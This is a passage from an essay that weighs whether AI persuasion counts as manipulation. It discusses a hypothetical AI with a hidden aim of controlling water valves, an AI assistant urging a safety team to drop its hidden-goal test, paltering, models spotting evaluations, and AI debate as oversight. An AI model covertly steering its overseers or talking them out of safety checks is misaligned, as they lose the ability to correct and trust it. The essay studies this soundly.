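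The looser version also counts *Teaching* as manipulation, which is a serious problem for anyone who accepts Kuhn's account of conversion. The engineer reasoned about every failure, but she found herself seeing pressure waves without ever concluding that she should, and Kuhn held that nobody converts by decision. If an influence is manipulative whenever its last step isn't reasoning, then Lavoisier manipulated every chemist who came to find the oxygen theory natural, and physics teachers manipulate their students with every problem set. Under the stricter version, none of these cases is manipulation, but neither is *Hidden Aim*.

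The best solution is probably to use Kuhn's own distinction between persuasion and conversion. The engineer can ask whether the sixty failures gave her good reason to think the new framework better than her old one, and that question has an answer whether or not her way of seeing has changed. But she has to answer it without relying on the new way of seeing, which will be harder the longer she has been immersed in it.

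Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Framing effects fit this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die, and few would guess that the wording had influenced them.

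Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because it is hard not to notice. Werner (2024) says in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Susser and his co-authors would classify open influence like this as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Other philosophers say that manipulators hide their intention rather than the influence itself. That view doesn't cover nagging either, since a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the intention plain.

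Neither AI hides its influence from the engineer. She can see the examples and the arguments. She may not notice the moment when her view changes, but she could easily learn that working through examples trains people to see things differently. *Hidden Aim* counts as manipulation only if the AI's purpose must also be visible. Galileo does worse than either AI by this standard, because he hid how much he was asking his readers to change.

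### Trickery and the standard of fault

People can nag or play on someone's emotions openly. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looked for what such tactics share with deception. He proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. His best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who feeds Othello misleading evidence that his wife is unfaithful and then inflames jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

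The definition needs a standard for what counts as falling short, and Noggle saw that reasonable people disagree about which facts are relevant and which feelings are appropriate. He considered an objective standard, the target's standard and the influencer's, and chose the influencer's. This makes manipulation like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. It also means people can tell whether they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to obey a rule against it.

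All three standards are hard to apply when the dispute is between frameworks. The AI in *Teaching* is leading the engineer astray by the standards she starts with, because it keeps drawing her attention to pressure readings from the far side of the city when the valve in front of her is broken. But it was pointing out what mattered by the standards she ends with. Phlogiston chemists could similarly have complained that Lavoisier made people attend to weights and forget the qualities of metals. An objective standard would settle the matter, but only for someone who already knew which framework was true.

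The influencer's standard avoids that problem, but it allows troubling forms of influence. Noggle accepted that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though the racist is open to other, perhaps worse, criticism. He also held that non-rational methods are not manipulative when they move people towards what the influencer thinks is ideal for them, as when a therapist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs. An AI convinced of its framework could therefore play on the engineer's emotions, or even condition her, without manipulating her, as long as it did not try to give her any belief, desire or feeling that it thought she ought not to have.

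Werner illustrates the point with an imaginary man called Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, yet by this definition he never manipulates them, because he never leads them away from what he thinks is ideal. If he has a weak moment and is kind to someone against his own values, that counts as manipulation. An AI whose training had given it strange ideas about what its overseers ought to believe would resemble Egon.

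*Teaching* is not trickery by the AI's own standard. *Hidden Aim* is harder to classify. The engineer ends up with true beliefs about the water network, but Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation goes to its own salaries. So the AI has manipulated her if it thinks its wish to control the valves is relevant to her decision and deliberately leaves it out. But it might consider that wish irrelevant if she only has to decide whether the framework is true.

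Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out the person who gives in to nagging, who may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, imagined a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug will help but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The pressure account, however, leaves out Iago, who can mislead Othello without pressuring him, and most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

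Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why the two are the same kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 proposal that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who yield to pressure act against their better judgment. It isn't yet clear that people who yield always do so against their better judgment. Neither AI pressures the engineer, but either would if it told her that only stubborn people still thought in terms of parts, or hinted that her colleagues had already moved on.

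### Manipulating with good arguments

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argued that an advocate who offers only good reasons can still be manipulating people. He rejected the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts people's rational capacities, meaning their abilities to check beliefs by logic, weigh options against their values, take in new information and act on the result. He considered several versions of this view and gave a counterexample to each.

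Manipulation need not bypass people's reasoning. A politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters relies on their reasoning, because he needs them to infer that he shares their beliefs. Manipulators can subvert reasoning by causing a state that interferes with it, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a new security law. But they can also exploit a weakness that is already there, without causing any such state. A doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment can tell her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients die, knowing that she would have insisted on the treatment if he had said that 90 per cent survive.

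A broader reading is that manipulation stops people's reasoning from performing its function, which is to serve their aims and values. Gorin replied with the case of Jacques, who believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has not lied, clouded Jacques's judgment or exploited a bias, and Jacques has reasoned well from his own beliefs and values.

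Jacques's story is open to the objection that reasoning should also guide people to what they really have reason to do, and that James exploited a mistaken belief about what makes life worth living. So Gorin added two cases in which the target's reasons are good by any standard. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true statements that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it, so she adopts whatever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. Those policies happen to be the right ones, and the voters choose her because of them.

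Gorin thinks that both people are manipulators because they care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good, and good reasons often work best. His argument depends on readers sharing his reaction to the cases, and someone could say that the man with the lie only planned to manipulate his friend and never did. That reply would not reassure an AI's overseer, because an AI could give accurate help for months in order to be believed later, and checking its arguments during those months would reveal nothing wrong.

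*Hidden Aim* closely resembles the candidate's campaign, and it needs a definition based on why the advocate chose the arguments. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence, meaning that manipulators choose their method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to the other person. He suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. An honest persuader would have, whereas a manipulator might have used the same one anyway. This definition covers emotional blackmail and a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment without caring about it, even if neither the blackmailer nor the politician wants the other person to make a mistake.

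An ulterior motive alone does not make persuasion manipulative. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not be manipulating anyone, even if she doesn't care about her readers' goals. The verdict on *Hidden Aim* therefore depends on whether the AI would have used flattery or a forged record if either had worked better than sound arguments. If so, it manipulated the engineer, even though it never needed to use them.

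In the formal version of this definition, Klenk adds the condition that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons, and anyone who violates either condition is a manipulator. Read literally, the definition makes a manipulator of a sincere teacher whose explanations nobody can follow, which is an awkward result. Klenk also accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that lovers manipulate each other harmlessly, so his use of the word is broader than that of people who use it as a criticism.

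The table gives each definition's verdict on the two cases.

| What manipulation is | *Teaching* | *Hidden Aim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence that involves no reasoning at all | No | No |
| Influence that works by something other than reasons | Yes, because the engineer never decides to see things differently | Yes, for the same reason |
| Hidden influence | No | No, unless the aim must be visible too |
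| Trickery, by the AI's standard (Noggle) | No | Only if the AI thinks its aim is relevant and deliberately omits it |
| Trickery, by the engineer's original standard | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No |
| Negligent influence (Klenk) | No | Yes, if the AI would have used bad arguments had they worked better |

### What a transcript leaves out

The engineer would read exactly the same words whether the AI was an honest teacher or a schemer, so a definition based only on the transcript would classify both cases the same way. Any definition that separates them has to rely on what the AI wanted, what it thought relevant or what it would have done in other circumstances, and a transcript shows none of these.

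Noggle admitted that this is a problem even between people. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was, how angry he thought Jones ought to be, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concluded that people can seldom be sure about a stranger, and he recommended encouraging people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame and punishment. But overseers can hardly rely on an AI to examine its own intentions.

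Klenk's question about what the influencer would have done is more promising, because researchers can rerun an AI but not a politician. They could put the same system in a situation where a misleading argument would work better than a sound one, and see which it uses. The result would be weaker evidence if the system knew it was being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

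Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *CogManip*, a set of tests for manipulation in conversation, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models write out private reasoning that the simulated user could not see, and their judges compared it with what the models told the user. This can expose a plan that the conversation alone would not. But the instructions gave each model a hidden objective and told it to write down its strategy for achieving it. A model with an aim of its own and no instruction to write about it might leave no such record.

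### New meanings for old words

An advocate can also change someone's mind by changing what a word means. In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described one way of doing this, which he called a "persuasive definition". It gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional force largely intact, and so redirects people's attitudes. His best-known example is "culture". In a community that uses the word to praise people who are widely read and know the arts, someone announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will start to admire different people, although nobody has shown them that imaginative sensitivity deserves admiration.

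New frameworks routinely change what words mean, as Lavoisier's did with "element", so redefinition alone can't make an argument manipulative. The danger comes from redefining words that carry approval or alarm. The water engineer used to call the network "safe" when every part had passed inspection. Under the new framework, the AI calls it safe when no pressure wave exceeds a certain limit. The word may still reassure her as it used to, even if nobody has inspected the valves for a year.

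The AI could avoid this by announcing the change and also stating its claim in the engineer's old vocabulary. It could say that no wave has exceeded the limit and that eleven valves are overdue for inspection. Kuhn thought only a partial restatement was possible, but even that would show her that "safe" no longer means what it did. She could then ask why the new kind of safety should matter to her as much as the old.

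Yue and colleagues list something close to this among their fifteen manipulation strategies. They call it obfuscation, and it includes redefining specialised terms to play down a risk or a violation. Without the condition about playing down a risk or violation, the strategy would include much of the history of science. But that condition can be hard to apply, because the two frameworks may disagree about whether there is a risk to play down. If the pressure-wave framework is right, some overdue inspections may matter less than the engineer thought.

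### The definitions AI researchers use

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation need a definition that lets them measure it, and most in 2026 have combined parts of the philosophical accounts. Bengio and colleagues say that experts often describe manipulation as influencing people, without their full awareness or understanding, to achieve a goal. They contrast it with honest, rational argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, and report that researchers dispute where one ends and the other begins.

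"Full understanding" is too much to require when someone is changing frameworks. The engineer could not fully understand the pressure-wave framework until she had learned to use it, so the AI influenced her without her full understanding for the first few weeks of *Teaching*. Authentic endorsement doesn't help much either. She endorses the framework at the end, but by standards she acquired while learning it, and effective indoctrination would also produce endorsement.

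*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens people's capacity to reason, either by exploiting their biases or by misrepresenting information. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people able to reflect. *Hidden Aim* fits neither description, because the AI has not been open about its goal but has not exploited a bias or misrepresented anything about the water network.

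One condition in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. They gave a model a covert goal, told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, and compared the results with those of a model told to use manipulative techniques. They recorded how often the models used such techniques separately from how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They called the change "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest and manipulative moves may both have contributed to it.

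They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. By their definition, manipulation always harms the process, even when it doesn't work, because it fails to respect people's ability to deliberate. The outcome is harmful only if people change in a way that goes against their interests. European Union law relies more on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An outcome test is hard to apply to a new framework, because people may need the framework to tell whether adopting it was good for them.

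*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics, defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly. The definition works well for anxiety or loneliness but less well for a taste for elegant theories. Kuhn's warning about scientists who convert for aesthetic reasons alone suggests that an AI that stresses how neatly its framework fits together may be exploiting a weakness for neatness. But the AI may instead be offering evidence, as McMullin thought Copernicus did. People who disagree about frameworks may also disagree about which of their habits of judgment are weaknesses.

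Some measures do not distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", which would include a student changing their mind after learning something surprising. Yue and colleagues define manipulation more carefully, as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation. But their measure of its effect on the simulated user could also count ordinary learning. They told the AI judge to ignore softer or more hesitant wording and to record an effect only if the user's way of understanding, explanatory framework, perception of risk or decision logic had changed.

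That instruction makes sense in their tests, where models given hidden objectives advised people on matters such as shopping and careers. Applied to *Teaching*, it would count the engineer's new framework as a sign that she had failed to resist manipulation. Their results also suggest that even detailed definitions are hard to apply consistently. Fourteen trained annotators used the same fifteen definitions, but their totals differed so much that Yue and colleagues had to rescale each person's scores before comparing them with the AI judge's. After rescaling, the correlation was 0.46, which is only moderate.

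### Which parts of the line survive

The philosopher Anne Barnhill, who has proposed her own definition of manipulation, has suggested that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on one. They can identify the feature of an influence that made someone suspicious and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. This suits a dispute between frameworks, because people can recognise some of these features without first deciding which framework is right.

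Lying is one of them, because an AI lies if it asserts something it believes to be false, whichever framework is true. Many of the most important lies would concern facts that both frameworks describe in the same words. The engineer can check what the AI says about the sixty failures against the gauge readings and repair logs. It may still be hard to tell a lie from an honest error, but either would be a reason to trust the AI less.

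People can also recognise pressure whichever framework's terms they use. A false deadline, a threat to withdraw help or a remark about stubborn people gives the engineer a motive to agree that has nothing to do with water, and it is no better as an argument if the framework turns out to be true.

Concealment can only partly distinguish manipulation from persuasion when the standards are in dispute. The AI can disclose its aims, the examples it considered and left out, and that it has changed the meaning of "safe", all without settling any question about pressure waves. But nobody can disclose everything, and supporters of the two frameworks will disagree about which other omissions are serious. An engineer who thinks in terms of parts would want to know the age of each valve, which an advocate of the new framework might sincerely consider a distraction.

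The rest of the line between persuasion and manipulation depends on the standards in dispute. An overseer usually can't judge whether the AI has drawn attention to irrelevant facts, given someone a faulty belief, exploited a bias or caused unwarranted confidence without knowing what is relevant, true or warranted, and that is part of what is in dispute. If she applied these tests with her old standards, she would reject sound frameworks along with bad ones. If she waited until she had adopted the new framework, she would probably find that the AI had done nothing wrong.

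Even with a reliable test for manipulation, the engineer would still have to decide whether to believe the AI. In *Hidden Aim*, the AI may have manipulated her, but its framework is true. An AI could also believe a false framework and teach it patiently and openly, only to help her understand, and she would have no complaint about how it had treated her.

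## Why is the judgment harder when the advocate is a more capable AI?

Suppose a team of researchers decides whether new AI systems are safe to release, partly by testing them for hidden goals. The team gives a system several hundred tasks, infers from its choices what outcome it seems to be pursuing, and then changes its instructions to see whether it still pursues that outcome. The test produces a goal score. A high score means the system may have a goal of its own that its instructions don't control, so the team doesn't release it.

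The team works with an AI research assistant that understands AI systems better than anyone on the team does. The assistant argues that the team's concept of a "goal" in AI systems is as confused as "phlogiston" was. It says that a system contains thousands of learned routines, each triggered by features of the situation, and that nothing inside the system corresponds to a goal. In its view, people think they see a goal when several routines happen to push towards the same result. It concludes that the goal score measures nothing and that the team should drop it and map the triggers instead.

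If the assistant is right and the team ignores it, they will keep using a meaningless number to decide which systems to release. Believing the assistant when it is wrong would also be a serious mistake, because the team would lose a check that might have caught a dangerous system, perhaps the assistant's own successor. Chemists once gave up a central concept in much this way, so the suggestion isn't absurd.

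### What scientific communities had

Chemists judging Lavoisier's theory could listen to Priestley, who knew as much chemistry as Lavoisier and raised objections that Lavoisier's side had to answer. Nobody on the safety team can match the assistant in this way when defending the old concept of "goal". A member who thinks the concept is sound can raise objections, but the assistant may answer them all only because it argues better than she does. The team could ask a second AI to defend the old concept, though an AI with similar training might make the same mistakes.

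Chemists could also ask colleagues who had learned to work with the oxygen theory and had no stake in Lavoisier's reputation. The safety team may have no one like that to ask, because any members who learn to think in triggers will learn it from the assistant, and the only other fluent users may be AIs.

Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist, described a similar loss after AI models refuted his best-known conjecture in October 2026. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview that appeared as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking. He said that people who solve a problem share how they got there, which is often worth more than the solution. He thought access to the AI model itself was the closest available substitute.

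It also helped that chemists and astronomers could wait years or decades for new evidence. AI systems produce new results much faster than people can absorb them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in one batch, according to Enter.co's Spanish-language report *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Later that month, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that his field was still struggling to digest the earlier results when the next one arrived. The safety team can decide to wait, but it will need some test in the meantime, and if the assistant is right, the team's current test is worthless.

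The assistant talks to each member of the team every day and can learn which arguments each finds convincing, whereas Galileo wrote one *Dialogue* for all his readers and couldn't watch how each responded. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) put tailored arguments to good use in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence, then gave the answers to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, and told it to argue against the theory. After three rounds of conversation, belief had fallen by about 20 per cent, and in the study that followed people up, it had not recovered two months later. The researchers think earlier attempts had failed partly because general rebuttals didn't address the particular evidence each believer had in mind.

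This advantage may be smaller than it seems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models information about the people they were trying to persuade, including their initial opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. This added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Conversation made much more difference and was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Conversation lets a model answer what someone has just said, but it also gives the model room for more material, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The conversations lasted about nine minutes, so the results don't show what an AI could learn about a colleague in a year.

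### Rewarded for being convincing

Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers and adjusting the models to produce the kind that rate highly. This rewards being right only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and otherwise rewards whatever convinces them. A model could therefore pick up habits of argument that win approval without intending to mislead. This matters most for arguments whose correctness listeners may be unable to judge, such as an AI's case for a new framework.

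A 2025 study by Hackenburg and his co-authors used a method close to training models on approval. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Nobody had asked for less accuracy, but the reward model did not take accuracy into account.

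The same study found a larger drop in accuracy between two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues assumed were the same size but which OpenAI had given different further training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so this doesn't show that training for approval was responsible. Training on persuasive material also doesn't always lower accuracy. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became more accurate and their persuasiveness hardly changed.

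### Moving belief apart from truth

In the full 2025 study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy position before and after, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Telling the model to give lots of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than giving it no strategy.

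People ought to respond to evidence, but the same instruction also made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce as many facts as possible starts to include false ones, and listeners don't notice.

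A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but it was still more persuasive than they were.

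The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half, instead of almost 300 words at once. This cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

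Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of true and false conclusions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of claims that fact-checking rated false when the model argued for the theory.

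| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

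Without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o argued people into these beliefs about as well as it argued them out. In the first experiment, people also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. But arguing against a theory was more than twice as likely to produce a very large change of mind. And GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points.

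The instruction to use only true claims cut the effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory once it had set out the facts. But even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in that experiment, belief still rose by about five points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. A model can pick suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two truths side by side to imply something false.

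Paltering is the main danger in the goal example. Even if the team checks every fact the assistant gives them and finds no errors, the framework could still be wrong, because the assistant chose which facts to give. It may have chosen them sincerely, picking the ones that are relevant under its own framework.

The researchers could undo the damage because they knew which side was right. After the experiment, they used a second conversation to tell people that the AI had misled them and to rebut its false claims, and people's belief fell below its starting level. Nobody could give the safety team such a correction without first knowing whether the assistant was wrong.

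Watching for manipulative tactics may not help much either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which a model tried to influence their choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, a model told to manipulate used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3 per cent of its replies. A model given only a covert goal did so in 8.8 per cent. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or behaviour on policy. People were swayed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned other groups. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an overseer who counted pressure tactics would learn little about whether an AI was changing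 her mind.

### From voters to experts

None of these experiments tested how experts judge a new framework. The participants were mostly paid online volunteers who talked for around ten minutes about matters they weren't responsible for. Akbulut and colleagues forbade them to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. Policy questions also depend partly on values, so someone may change their mind without being wrong before or after. The safety team has months, colleagues and laboratory equipment, and its question depends much more on evidence.

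Knowledge seems to protect people a little. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people with more education were also slightly harder to persuade. But people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and a team is likely to trust an assistant that has been right for years.

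Having to answer for a belief in public may protect people more. In their last experiment, Costello et al. (2026) asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models had substantially raised private belief, but none significantly raised the share of people who would post in the theory's favour. After a model argued against the theory, that share fell by about 24 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. Overseers might also be more careful if they had to publish their reasons.

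Much of the effect on political opinions also wears off. When Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would help a voter whose next election is a year away more than it would help the safety team if it had cancelled the goal test in the first week.

We therefore can't infer much about experts from the sizes of these effects. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain did not predict results in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Judging a framework differs more from all three domains than they differ from each other. The reason people went wrong probably does carry over, though. They couldn't check a rapid stream of claims, and true claims could still lead them to a false conclusion. Experts can usually check claims in their own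 field, but the safety team's expertise is in measuring goals. When the assistant talks about triggers, the team may depend on it nearly as much as a volunteer in an online study would.

### Checking the result without learning the concepts

This would matter much less if people could check an AI's results without adopting its concepts. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and computer scientists checked some of the most important results in their fields this way.

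One of these results concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, the problem is to decide whether any choice of values meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. For some constant δ > 0, every algorithm would need at least about 2 to the power δn steps on the hardest cases.

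On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation. Aaronson gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The factor 1/√log n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant δ, and the hypothesis is therefore false.

Computer scientists could rely on these proofs before understanding them because both companies had checked them with Lean, a program that verifies that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company completed the Lean check the next day. *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, an article on the Polish site GeekWeek, reports that no human had fully worked through the results when the companies announced them. A reader who trusts Lean only has to make sure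 that the statement it checked is the one that matters, which takes some care. *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech report on Root.cz, notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

Lean also makes it less important who the judges are, because anyone can run the check on a Lean proof. OpenAI had arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, to lead a review. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel recommended against choosing particular people for early access, partly because a company could select favourable reviewers and borrow their reputations.

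Computer scientists soon began working from the result. On 1 November, a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's complexity-theory blog (2026) assumed that both companies' proofs were correct. That autumn, in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) worked to repair the many results that had assumed the hypothesis. They proposed replacing it with a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and showed that the usual way of proving such results still works with it.

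In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen described accepting a result before understanding its proof. In 2016 he had proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing theory. He had always meant to return to the stronger version, but OpenAI's AI proved it first. He wrote that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but that he would need some time to digest it.

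Yuen had good reason to believe the result before he could think in the way that produced it. In Kuhn's terms, he was persuaded without being converted, and the persuasion didn't depend on how well anyone argued. Similarly, outside mathematics, Poisson could test Fresnel's theory by looking for a bright spot, without believing that light was a wave. If overseers can always check an AI's result without adopting its framework, they can ignore its argument, and its skill at persuasion hardly matters.

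### When the question itself is to be replaced

People had written down each of these mathematical questions before an AI answered it. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated their hypothesis decades earlier, in terms that the whole field used in the same way. Williams felt vindicated by the refutation and Impagliazzo was less cheerful, but they agreed on what it would mean for the hypothesis to be false. The field lost an assumption, but "variable", "algorithm" and "running time" kept their meanings, and Brunner and colleagues stated the replacement in the same terms.

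Even finding some of the answers may not have required new concepts. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model used existing mathematical tools, and that a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required more original ideas. So few of the AI results that people have successfully checked resemble the safety team's case.

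A check also settles only the question being checked. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing over older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than anyone could write down. The refutation is correct but for now makes no practical difference. Computer scientists could see both facts because they already had the vocabulary to ask about each.

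The safety team could try to use Lean too. The assistant could write a formal definition of "goal" and prove that no system built in a certain way can have one. Lean would confirm that the proof was valid, but the team would have to decide for themselves whether the definition captured what they had been worried about. Phlogiston chemists who believed in negative weight faced the same problem, because the argument from weight was valid but relied on a premise they rejected.

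Predictions would help more. The assistant could predict, in words the team already uses, which systems will delete files without permission and which will stop when told to, and the team could check the results. If the assistant's trigger maps predicted this behavior much better than the goal score did, the team would have good reason to use the maps. It would not yet have good reason to drop the goal test. The team built that test to catch systems that behave well on ordinary tasks but not when the stakes are high, and even a thousand correct predictions about ordinary tasks are weak evidence about how such systems behave in high-stakes cases.

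If the team objected, the assistant could reply that they were still asking whether the system was secretly pursuing something, and that this was the confused question it had told them to give up. The assistant might be right. Lavoisier's followers stopped asking what made the metals alike, and they did better chemistry as a result. But chemists could safely leave that question alone for a century, whereas the safety team would be taking an AI system's advice to give up the question it uses to decide which systems to release.

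## What does debate between AIs assume about the judge's concepts?

In the goal example, nobody on the safety team could defend the old concept as well as the assistant attacked it, but a second AI might. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed overseeing AIs by having two of them debate each other. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a judge could get correct answers to questions far beyond her own ability, as long as she can tell who won.

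### How a debate narrows to one point

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They may give the same answer, since neither has to defend a false answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave her the most true and useful information, and the other debater loses.

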